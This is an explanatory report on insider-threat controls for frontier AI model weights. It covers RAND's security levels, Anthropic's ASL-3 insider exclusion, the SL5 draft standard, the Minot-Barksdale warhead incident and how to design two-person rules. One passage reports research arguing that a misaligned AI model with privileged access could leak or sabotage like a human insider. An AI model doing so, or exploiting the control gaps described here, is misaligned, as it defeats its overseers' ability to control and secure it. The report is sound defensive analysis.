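# Insider-threat controls for frontier AI model weights when staff do not understand the threat

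## Model weights, insiders and the controls placed on staff

Insider-threat controls for AI model weights are the procedures and devices a developer uses to try to stop people with access from stealing its models or helping someone else steal them. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model without its developer. Many of the safeguards around weights are procedural controls, which work only if people carry out prescribed steps. For example, an engineer reads a colleague's request before approving it, or a guard compares the number on a seal with the number on a list. Some of these people have jobs far removed from AI research and may never have heard what a thief could do with the files.

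### Why a stolen copy matters

Much of the vocabulary of this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organization, on how to protect the most advanced models from theft. RAND focused on the weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and training also requires data and algorithmic techniques. A thief who has the weights can skip that work but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

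A thief who copies the weights leaves the original files in place and the developer's service running, so the theft can go unnoticed. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy or stop the thief from copying it again. The developer's own safeguards also do not apply to it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this loss of safeguards as the main reason for guarding weights, because someone running the model on their own machines escapes monitoring and can question it indefinitely about, say, a biological weapon. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

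Controls on model weights have to stop a theft while it is under way. A broken seal or an odd log entry that somebody notices a week later may identify the culprit, but it will not bring the weights back. Such evidence still deters theft and can stop a second one.

The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which helps defenders. Nobody can memorise them the way an engineer can memorise the architecture. Moving them over a network also takes time, which is why some developers cap the rate at which data can leave.

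### Who comes near the weights

RAND listed five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. Each has its own staff. Researchers train the model further and study its internals, while infrastructure engineers maintain the storage and the software that loads the weights onto chips. Where a cloud company owns the building, its technicians replace failed parts in the racks, and guards control entry. Couriers may also be needed, because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would require developers to send any large transfer between their most protected sites on encrypted physical media. Staff whose jobs don't involve computers can also pose a risk. OpenAI tells its employees to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has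 compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried in October 2026.

Few staff need to read the weights themselves. RAND pointed out that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to the full weights, and it treated reducing the number of people with authorized access as a critical part of any defence against insiders. But a technician who has no permission to read the weights may still open and work on the machine that stores them.

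In this report, an insider is a person with authorized access who uses it to cause harm, whether on purpose, under coercion or unwittingly. This follows US government usage. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) collected the government's definitions in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* and found two elements in them, authorized access and a damaging act. Malice isn't required, so the term also covers someone who causes damage through carelessness or while sincerely believing the act was harmless.

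Malicious insiders are motivated by money, a grievance or a cause. A former Twitter employee was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced to 42 months. Prosecutors said he had passed on the private data of the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Coercion is harder to see from outside. RAND lists extortion, bribery and planted job candidates among the ways to steal weights, and Randy Watt, a security consultant, told the *Journal* that spies may look for personal secrets to blackmail staff with. An unwitting insider might approve a request without reading it or hold a door for someone with a convincing badge.

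How much it matters that staff understand a control depends on the type of insider. A malicious insider may already understand it well, and a fuller explanation might help him get around it. An insider who is being blackmailed may welcome a rule that makes it impossible to comply with the blackmailer, provided he knows the rule exists for cases like his. An unwitting insider's ignorance of the threat is a large part of the problem.

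Two further cases are borderline under this definition. The first is an outsider who has stolen an employee's password and so looks like that employee to the computer. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce this risk. The second is an AI model with privileged access to an organization's systems. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such a model can leak or sabotage much as an employee can, and that existing insider programmes, which mostly define an insider as a person, do not cover it. They add that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not show that a deployed model will behave the same way. Thiergart and colleagues accept misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to such models.

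### Two people, a seal and a log

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive act. Its software form, dual authorization, requires a second person to approve an action before the system carries it out. Its physical form, two-person integrity, means that nobody is ever alone with the asset. A tamper-evident seal is meant to show that someone has opened a container, cabinet or server, but it does little to stop them from doing so. An access log records who accessed an asset, when, and what they did.

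None of these controls is unique to AI. When Anthropic announced its 2025 protections, it said it had adopted two-party authorization for access to weights from other security-conscious organizations. Such rules governed the handling of bombs, drugs and cash long before that, so there is a record of how they work in daily use.

### The security levels

RAND's main contribution was a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs. SL2 adds professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. SL3 adds organized cybercrime and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should withstand the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than a hundred such operations a year. SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

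Insiders enter the threat model only at the third level, SL3. RAND warned that SL2 leaves them out even though they are one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 includes approval by more than one party for sensitive acts, an insider threat programme, and security training for all employees, whether or not they have access to weights. It also includes enforcing security policies through code rather than relying on people to comply manually. Training depends on staff understanding what they are guarding against, while enforcement through code is meant to work even if they don't.

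The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND's team interviewed 32 people, two of them insider-threat specialists, and used workshops and rounds of comment to score the feasibility of 38 attack methods. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their answers varied widely on how feasible the human methods (bribery, extortion, planted candidates) are. The levels are therefore a reasonable common language but weak evidence of how often insiders would succeed.

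Two documents published in 2026 turn parts of the scale into lists of controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August, is a framework of 262 controls against organized cybercrime and insiders. RAND researchers adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. They aimed them at 31 highly feasible attack methods and designed them to be adopted in steps over six to 12 months.

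The other document is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard for SL5, the top of the scale, written by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026). The task force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand skilled people, years of time and a budget of up to a billion dollars. They focus on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The listed contributors include security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former one from Google DeepMind, though the draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement of its contents.

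Under this draft every position in the company receives one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how close it comes to the protected models and the infrastructure around them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. All five levels fill in a background questionnaire modelled on the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and SenL-4 and SenL-5 add interviews with the candidate and with referees. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the bottom and every 13 at the top. What people sign, and where they may go, also depends on the level:

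| Level | What the access agreement contains or adds | Entry to rooms where protected models may be stored or processed |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | Only with a SenL-5 escort |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Only with a SenL-5 escort |
| SenL-4 | Acknowledgement of dual authorization; notice of travel | Only with a SenL-5 escort |
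| SenL-5 | Rules specific to custodians; restrictions after leaving the job | Without an escort, but never alone |

The escort rule for everyone below SenL-5 also applies to vendors. A technician replacing a part would therefore work under a custodian's supervision, and the protection would depend on whether the custodian can tell a repair from an attack. Similarly, the SenL-4 agreement requires a signature accepting the dual-authorization rule, but signing does not show that the signer understands why the rule exists. However, the draft adopts the NIST text on insider threat programmes, which calls for insider-threat awareness training for employees.

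Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company cannot investigate its employees as a government can, and their draft leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough against states. They cite this as a reason dual authorization is particularly important. A developer that can learn less about the people it hires has to rely more on procedures that those same people carry out.

All of these documents are proposals without legal force. RAND said its 2024 benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The August 2026 framework is a research organization's recommendation, and the SL5 text is a first draft that its writers expect to revise heavily.

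### Which insiders Anthropic undertook to stop

Companies also make their own commitments. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in which insiders it covers.

The ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy aimed for strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees." A footnote to the last term separates basic from sophisticated insider risk. Basic risk comes from insiders with no standing or temporary access to systems that process weights, and sophisticated risk comes from those who have such access or can request it. Anthropic committed to robust controls against basic risk but put sophisticated risk out of scope, along with insiders compromised by a state.

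"Sophisticated" is a misleading word here because the test is access, not skill. An engineer who is allowed to request temporary access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider, and one who is not counts as basic, however skilled either may be. Anthropic requires any employee who needs the weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval. Oddly, the footnote puts everyone who can make that request outside the group that Anthropic's standard had to stop. The two-person rule is still worth having because it makes a single stolen account less useful, which is the benefit Anthropic claims for it, and it may well stop some dishonest engineers. RAND's SL3 makes no comparable exception.

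Anthropic presented the exclusion as an interim step and said it would work on better mitigations against sophisticated insiders, among other things. It reported more than 100 controls at the time. That figure is not directly comparable with RAND's 262, because Anthropic counted only the controls it had added to an existing programme.

Anthropic's models run partly in data centres owned by cloud companies, and the footnote also started a dispute over whether the technicians and managers there count as insiders. Critics outside Anthropic said that only its own staff do. They argued that a cloud company's employees who set out to steal the weights would be a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to protect against, and they doubted that it could keep that promise against people whose employer owns the building. People at Anthropic defined insiders more broadly to include partners'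 staff with authorized access, which puts the most dangerous of them under the exclusion. They also said that the ASL-3 protections apply in partners' data centres as they do elsewhere.

The wording favours the critics, since the footnote is attached to "internal employees". Official usage supports the wider reading, because the definitions that Pistillo and colleagues collected are based on authorized access and include contractors. Those definitions still leave it unclear whether a data-centre technician counts, since he is authorized to open the rack but not to read the data it holds. Whether he could read the data anyway is a technical question. Defenders of the cloud companies say that the companies' servers give operators no way to access a customer's data, but Thiergart and colleagues observe that the security designs of current commercial AI chips do not account for physical attacks.

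Under either reading, these people were still subject to controls, because Anthropic required its partners to adopt equivalent measures, including insider threat protections, audit logs, code review by more than one person, and approval before anyone gains access. But the partner's staff carry out these procedures, and what they know about the reasons for them depends on what Anthropic and the partner have told them.

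### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI has described its controls in more general terms. A spokesperson told the *Journal* that the company has a security team with experience in insider risk, among other fields, but the statement doesn't specify which insiders the company aims to stop. OpenAI's staff training is more specific. Mint reports that the company has warned employees about strangers who make friends at a playground and agents who offer romance, and that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

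In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, with using or trying to use an electronic device to intercept spoken conversations. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind the television. Investigators think it had been there since about 28 September. They say that cameras recorded the engineer near the room several times, although he was not authorized to enter it, and that on 5 October he went in and looked behind the television. They also say that security staff found a second, similar device later that day in a bag he had left unattended. He was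 arrested on 9 October and first appeared in court on 13 October, with a detention hearing scheduled for 19 October.

No court has ruled on these allegations. His attorney called them "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. The authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government was involved.

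The case also did not involve weights. The allegations concern a different kind of secret, meeting-room talk about research, products and business dealings. In a report on protecting the know-how behind AI systems, RAND explains that a developer can gather its weights in one place and secure them, whereas technical insights are spread over documents, conversations and people's heads. The charge is evidence that American authorities are willing to prosecute spying from inside these companies, as a former Google engineer's conviction in January for stealing AI trade secrets had already shown. It provides little evidence of how hard it would be for an employee to copy a model.

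Staff found the recorder because they noticed a small object behind a television and took it seriously, which shows that the defence can depend on the judgement of whoever happens to be there. A courier who notices a scratched seal is in much the same position, as is an engineer who gets a colleague's request for the weights at the end of a long day. Each can complete the prescribed step in a few seconds, and the paperwork will look the same whether or not they knew what they were looking for. Do the controls still protect the weights when the people applying them do not know why they exist?

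## What happens to a security procedure when staff do not know its purpose

Following a security procedure can involve three separate things: carrying out the step, noticing that something is wrong, and acting on it. Suppose an engineer needs a colleague's approval before he can copy model weights. The colleague carries out the step when she opens his request and approves or refuses it. She notices something wrong if she remembers that he moved to another project last month and has no use for the weights. She acts if she refuses the request and tells the security team, which may delay his work and damage their friendship.

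Staff who don't know why a rule exists can still carry out its steps, because the instructions spell them out and a supervisor can check that they were done. Noticing a suspicious request is harder. No instructions can list everything that might be wrong with one, so staff need some idea of what a thief would do. Acting on a suspicion also has downsides for them, and people are less willing to accept those for a rule whose purpose they can't see.

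An organization can write checks for some signs of trouble into the procedure. For example, a guard who compares the number on a seal with the number on a list needs to know only that the two should match. But this works only for signs that somebody anticipated.

Staff may also fail to act when they do understand a threat. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), a collection of security failures written for managers of nuclear sites, describes the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned others in his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported his. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. His colleagues hardly needed training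 to see what the remark might mean, but they had reasons not to report a fellow member.

### The case for obedience

An organization has good reasons to want staff who follow a procedure exactly and don't think much about it. If everyone handles requests the same way, an unusual request stands out. When approvers rely on their own sense of what the rule is for, some will allow what others would refuse, and a dishonest engineer can learn whom to ask.

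People who know what a rule is for can also find reasons to make an exception. In 1984, Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, had received death threats and had recently ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. According to Bunn and Sagan, she refused because removing guards of one faith would damage her reputation as a secular leader. She knew about the threat and the reason for the precaution, but judged that something else mattered more. Two of those guards killed her that October. In another case, Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to its need for better security.

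There is also an argument for secrecy, because an insider who knows less about the defences has less to exploit. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also knew which job moves would lead to a lie detector test and avoided them. Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, also describe Edward Snowden, a systems administrator for the US National Security Agency whose tasks included watching for security weaknesses. He arranged a transfer to a site in Hawaii that had not yet installed software to monitor unusual activity and copied files there with simple tools.

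This last argument is weaker than it seems. Hanssen and Snowden learned about the defences by working on them, and nobody had to explain to either man why the rules existed. Knowing where the monitoring was weak or missing helped them. A developer can explain a rule's purpose without revealing how it monitors compliance. For example, it can tell its engineers that a second person approves each copy of the weights because a colleague might be facing blackmail, but not which transfers set off an alarm. The separation isn't perfect, because the most convincing explanations use real failures, which reveal something about weak points.

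### Two views of rules

Safety researchers have argued for decades about how much judgement to leave to the people who apply a rule. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the literature since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposed views. On one view, rules are fixed, complete limits that management imposes on workers, and breaking them is bad behaviour to suppress. On the other, experts work out rules locally, and much of their competence lies in adapting those rules to situations too varied for any rulebook to cover. Busby and Iszatt-White, in *Rationalizing Violation*, likewise describe a literature "sharply divided" over whether rule-breaking is dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by.

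People who favour strict compliance and people who favour worker judgment can both point to disasters that support their view. Workers can follow a procedure when the situation calls for something else, or depart from it and make a mistake. Either way, an inquiry will find that they should have known better. Pressing harder for compliance reduces improvised errors but leaves workers helpless in situations that the procedure's author didn't foresee. Hale and Borys draw on both views and propose that organizations keep monitoring how their rules work in practice and adapting them. That puts much of the responsibility on whoever manages the rules, not just on the worker who faces an awkward case.

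Security complicates the argument for letting staff use their judgement, because a thief, unlike a machine, may invent an emergency to get a worker to skip a step. An engineer who says that a customer's service will fail in ten minutes unless someone waives the approval could be honest, or he could be the person the approval is meant to stop. Halting a transfer by mistake causes a delay, while waiving a check by mistake may let someone steal the weights. A developer could therefore encourage all staff to halt transfers that look wrong, but almost never let them skip a check because it looks unnecessary.

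Staff also need to understand security procedures because people drop steps that seem pointless to them. Bunn and Sagan write that employees typically do not comply with rules they think are senseless, and then start to treat security in general as somebody else's problem. They cite an estimate by Roger Johnston, who specializes in finding weaknesses in security systems, that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organization are pointless, ineffective or harmful. This is only one estimate, and it depends on what he counts as pointless. But if he is even roughly right, staff need some way to tell the useless rules from the vital ones. Those who don't know the reasons for the rules will probably judge them by how inconvenient they are, even though vital rules are often inconvenient.

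### Drift

Drift is the gradual departure of daily practice from the written procedure. It usually starts when someone sensibly shortens a check to save time and nothing bad happens. Others copy the short version, and new staff learn it as the normal procedure. After a few years, the people who wrote the full version may be the only ones who know it.

The best-known accounts of how procedures erode are studies of accidents. *Friendly Fire* (2000), by the army officer Scott Snook, examines how American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. It describes local units slowly moving away from procedures that other units assumed they still followed. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, shows how space shuttle engineers came to accept damage to the rubber seals of the booster rockets because shuttle after shuttle had returned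 safely. Those engineers knew exactly what the seals were for, which suggests that explaining a procedure's purpose to staff may not be enough to prevent drift.

Security procedures are even more prone to drift than safety procedures. Insiders presumably rarely try to steal model weights, so skipping a check almost always does no harm, and the person who skips it notices only the time saved. Drift is worse when staff don't know what a check is for, because they may cut the part that matters, for example by keeping the signature but no longer looking inside the box. Staff who know the purpose can at least shorten the check without losing that part.

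### What happened at Oak Ridge

The wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were close to an experiment in having uninformed staff do dangerous work. The plants enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb, and the army kept most workers from knowing what they were making.

In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman describes a safety problem at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge. A colleague visiting from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The army had estimated how much uranium a bomb needs and reasoned that the plant would never have that much in one place. It had not realized that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a lethal chain reaction. Feynman says he went to Oak Ridge, insisted that the staff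 had to know how the danger arose, and explained it to them, and that they then redesigned the plant.

Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan District of the US atomic bomb project, describes an apparent counterexample in his memoir *The Road to Trinity* (1987). Young local women operated the calutrons, machines that separated uranium with magnets, without knowing what they were making. Nichols noticed that they were producing more than the scientists who had developed the machines, and the women won a contest between the two groups. He thought they did better because they followed their training, while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials.

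The two stories are consistent because the tasks differed. The operators only had to keep readings within a range that somebody who understood the machine had already set. The staff who stored the uranium had to deal with a danger that their instructions didn't cover, because the people who wrote the instructions didn't know about it either.

Neither story is strong evidence, though. Both come from memoirs published about four decades later, and Feynman in particular liked telling entertaining stories. One is about safety and the other about output, so neither shows whether uninformed workers were better or worse at preventing theft.

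Feynman tells one Oak Ridge story about theft. He showed a colonel there that a visitor could learn part of a safe's combination while its door was open, and advised him to have staff keep their safes shut. The colonel instead asked staff whether Feynman had been near their offices and told those who said yes to change their combinations. If the story is true, the colonel acted promptly and thoroughly, but he thought the danger was Feynman rather than the open safes.

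### From Minot to Barksdale

A much better documented case dates from August 2007, when the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Major General Douglas Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's own inquiry, drew on interviews with more than 70 witnesses. A task force of outside advisers to the Pentagon then looked for wider causes and published the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

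The Air Force was moving old cruise missiles to Barksdale by a method called tactical ferry. Crews at Minot took out the warheads, fitted inert payloads, and hung the missiles under the wings of a B-52 bomber, six to a pylon. Planners had picked two pylons for the flight of 30 August. About two weeks earlier, a maintenance supervisor replaced one of them with another pylon whose parts were closer to their expiry date. The change was reasonable, and staff prepared the replacement properly. But the supervisor did not tell everyone, and the informal slides that people worked from still listed the original pylon. The mistake spread from the slides to the official schedule and to a whiteboard in the handling section. So on the morning of 29 August, a handling team went to fetch a pylon that still carried six nuclear warheads.

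Several people should have caught the mistake. Raaberg and the Defense Science Board between them describe these checks:

| Who | What the procedure required | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Handling team at the storage shelter | Check the payload of every missile inside before any other work | Did not complete the check; the pylon left 22 minutes after the shelter opened |
| Tow driver | Confirm the payload before hooking up the trailer | Towed the pylon without confirming it |
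| Munitions controller | Look up the pylon's status before allowing the move | Gave permission without looking |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payloads before accepting the load | Accepted the load without verifying it |
| Loading crew | Confirm that every missile was set to SAFE; no payload check | Did everything required |
| B-52 radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Looked at one, on the pylon with inert payloads |
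| Ground crew at Barksdale | Check the payloads after unloading | Checked, and found the warheads |

The loading crew did its job correctly on each missile but did not find the six nuclear warheads, because its manual did not require anyone to look at the payload.

To check the missiles at the shelter, someone only had to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window in each one and read the label inside. One of the drivers testified that he saw nobody even carrying a flashlight. The pylons also looked different from the outside. The correctly prepared one had a sheet of paper on each side that read "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", and the other had none. Surveillance cameras photographed both as they left the storage area. Raaberg called the team's failure to see the difference "simply baffling".

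One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, did notice. While the team was at the shelters, an assistant supervisor in the handling section told her by telephone which pylons were moving. She said that one of them had never been through her shop and was not ready, and he promised to get back to her. He didn't find the pylon on the schedule he checked, so he called the team's chief, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the pylon was on the whiteboard. A second schedule and the whiteboard both listed it, which satisfied him, and he never called her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if he had.

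She noticed the problem because she knew her own shop's work, and she reported it immediately. The assistant supervisor took her seriously enough to check, but he only compared records with each other and was reassured when they matched, although they shared the same mistake. A team with a flashlight could still have inspected the missiles themselves. Someone who approves a request for model weights because it matches an entry in a ticketing system is making the same kind of comparison, and will be wrong whenever the entry is wrong.

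### Ignorance, routine or workload

Everyone involved knew that nuclear warheads are dangerous, but several did not know what their own check consisted of. The controller testified that nobody had trained him to verify the status of pylons on the move, and his supervisor said he had never trained controllers to do so. Raaberg reports this but writes elsewhere that someone had taught them to use the database. A member of the handling team who was new to the job thought his task was to open the doors. The Defense Science Board talked to other crews and found some who did not think "verify" on their checklist meant a physical look. The navigator said that crews had learned to check only one missile. None of those aboard had touched a real missile of this type, and their group at Barksdale told Raaberg that they were only ferrying "carcasses".

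That word shows why staff skipped most of the steps: they were certain the missiles were empty, so looking for warheads seemed a waste of time. The driver of the correctly prepared pylon admitted skipping his check because he was sure it was a ferry load, and he happened to be right. These people seem to have thought the payload check was for when they were handling nuclear weapons, but its purpose was to find out whether they were handling any. They fully understood the danger but did not know what the control was for.

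That belief took hold through routine. Crews at Minot had already sent more than 200 missiles to Barksdale and knew the work well, according to a Sun Journal reconstruction based on anonymous sources. The Defense Science Board found a textbook case of gradual drift from procedure. A proper shelter check should take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else begins, but crews had started hooking up the trailer during the check. Orange cones and several placards had once marked inert missiles, but Minot had come to use only a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, although it still required one for the warheads of its intercontinental missiles. The squadron printed and signed a weekly schedule, but Raaberg found that nobody followed it, including the commander.

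Inspections should have caught some of this. Minot had passed most of its nuclear inspections since 1996, but an unannounced evaluation in June 2007 found two handlers failing the procedure for entering a shelter and checking missiles. One of them was the staff sergeant who filled the same role on 29 August. Raaberg dismissed this as a "sliver" of a trend. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Defense Science Board's task force, was more critical of the inspectors. He told senators that inspections had become "more and more limited" in scope, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

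There is less evidence that workload was a cause. In *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the case, Senator John Warner said that an Air Force review blamed the strain of 17 years at war. At Minot, handlers often worked through lunch, and supervisors hurried a planning meeting on 23 August to finish before a power cut. Staff also began overlapping checks and towing to save time. But overwork does not easily explain why a navigator looked at only one missile out of 12, or why a supervisor did not return a phone call.

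Officials disagreed about the extent of the problem. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the committee that the cause was a breakdown of leadership and discipline "among a small group of airmen". The committee's chairman, Senator Carl Levin, said that attention to nuclear discipline had been eroding since the end of the Cold War. Warner said in his statement that these two findings, an isolated incident and a long decline, seemed to contradict each other. The Defense Science Board's evidence better supports a long decline, because the Board found the same confusion among crews who had nothing to do with the flight. The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily withdrew 90 people from nuclear duties.

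The ground crew who finally caught the error had no more reason for suspicion than anyone at Minot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes*, five airmen drove up to the bomber at about 8:30 in the evening, nine hours after it landed, expecting a routine unloading. They followed the procedure and found the warheads, which had been missing for about a day and a half. This is the incident's best evidence for plain obedience, since a step that people carry out every time will catch a mistake they don't expect. Raaberg credited Barksdale's disciplined maintenance staff, who worked from a single shared schedule, and contrasted them with the base's flight crews, who had largely stopped practising nuclear work. However, Barksdale had failed an inspection in 2005, partly over procedures for loading weapons and entering shelters.

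Nobody at Minot was trying to steal a warhead, which limits the lesson for model weights. The Barksdale crew needed only to read a label that an honest colleague had put there, whereas an insider stealing weights would try to make the label look right. Minot shows that several people in a row can skip a check because each assumes somebody else has done it, and a thief would probably get past them more easily than the warheads did by accident. It doesn't show how well the same checks, faithfully done, would work against someone trying to deceive the people doing them.

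### The Thursday monitor and the propped door

When Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, he found a case of drift that does bear on theft. Anyone leaving the vault that held weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. When Bunn asked why there were two, the official showing him around explained that the building next door made medical isotopes, and that on Thursdays its chimney released enough radiation to set off the American monitor. So on Thursdays the staff switched off the American monitor and relied on the less sensitive Russian one.

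Bunn and Sagan point out that every insider knew the detector was weaker on Thursdays and would plan a theft for that day. The staff evidently knew what the monitor detected, and the official saw nothing embarrassing in the arrangement. It was even fairly sensible as a protection against accidents, since stray radiation from next door is not evidence of a problem in the vault, and a weaker detector one day in five might be a tolerable risk. The arrangement fails only against a person who can choose the day. Bunn and Sagan think this blind spot is common among people with a background in engineering and safety, who learn to guard against natural disasters and breakdowns rather than people who study the defences.

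Their other Russian example is a photograph from a 2001 report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending. It shows a security door at a nuclear site that someone had propped wide open on the day American auditors visited. Bunn and Sagan infer that the staff didn't see this as a problem. People who knew they were breaking an important rule would presumably have shut the door for the visitors. The photograph doesn't show whether anyone had explained the rule to them.

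Guards have made similar choices in both countries. Some have patrolled with unloaded guns, apparently because their managers wanted no accidental shots on their shift. Others, tired of false alarms, have switched off intrusion detectors. In each case, staff gave up protection against an intruder they had never seen to remove a hazard or nuisance they faced every week. Weariness with false alarms also helped three protesters reach a uranium store at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in 2012.

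AI developers could easily create a similar predictable gap in their own security. Suppose a company caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and training runs hit the cap whenever they save a large copy to another site. The engineers might get permission to lift the cap during those saves. They would know that it limits data transfers, but the exception would look harmless to anyone thinking about network faults. The schedule of saves would then tell everyone on the team when the cap was off.

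## Setting up a two-person rule for model weights

If one engineer can lift the cap on outgoing data without asking anyone, he can also lift it to steal the weights. A developer setting up a two-person rule therefore needs to cover the acts that weaken other controls as well as the act of copying. Thiergart and colleagues leave the list to each organization but put the emphasis on operations involving protected models and the cryptographic keys that guard them. A reasonable list would include these acts:

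| Act | What one person could do alone | What the second person has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or exporting weights | Take a copy | Which files are going where, and whether the task needs them |
| Changing an egress limit | Make a theft fast enough to succeed | The new limit, how long it lasts, and who restores the old one |
| Granting access or adding an approver | Create an accomplice | Whether the person's current job requires it |
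| Releasing keys | Make encrypted weights readable | Which machine receives the key and what software it runs |
| Moving or destroying drives | Record a drive as destroyed and keep it | The serial number, on the drive itself |
| Entering the machine room | Attach a device or remove a drive | What the other person touches |

A developer can use dual authorization for copying, egress limits, access and keys, because software handles them. Drives and machine rooms need two-person integrity, because software cannot stop someone from physically removing a drive.

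A two-person rule also needs to cover adding approvers, which is easy to overlook. An administrator who can add their own second account to the list of approvers can send a request from one account and approve it from the other. Anyone who can edit the approval software without review can also bypass the rule. Anthropic's post *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends what the company calls two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. That would include the approval software, but it would require many more approvals.

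### What the second person has to know

The strictest definition of the two-person rule comes from the rules for handling nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, requires at least two authorized people to be present for any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Each must be able to "detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in that operation and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply to it. The armed services certify them through training, an evaluation of technical proficiency and a programme that assesses reliability.

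American rules for cryptographic keys use similar language. The Committee on National Security Systems sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems. Its glossary definition of two-person integrity requires at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized security procedures in the task.

The NIST control on dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires much less. Organizations choose which commands and actions need dual authorization. According to NIST's accompanying note, two authorized people must then approve each one before it goes ahead, but neither has to understand what they are approving. NIST notes that dual authorization is also known as two-person control, the term the military uses for its nuclear teams. A developer could therefore use the military's name for the rule without requiring the second person to understand the action,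 which is what makes that person useful.

Thiergart and colleagues add a clearance requirement to the NIST text. At least one SenL-5 custodian, a member of the most heavily vetted staff group, must take part in dual authorization for operations on weights. But they don't specify whether the custodian must be the requester or the approver. If the custodian requests the weights, the approver could be someone with less vetting and less knowledge of the system.

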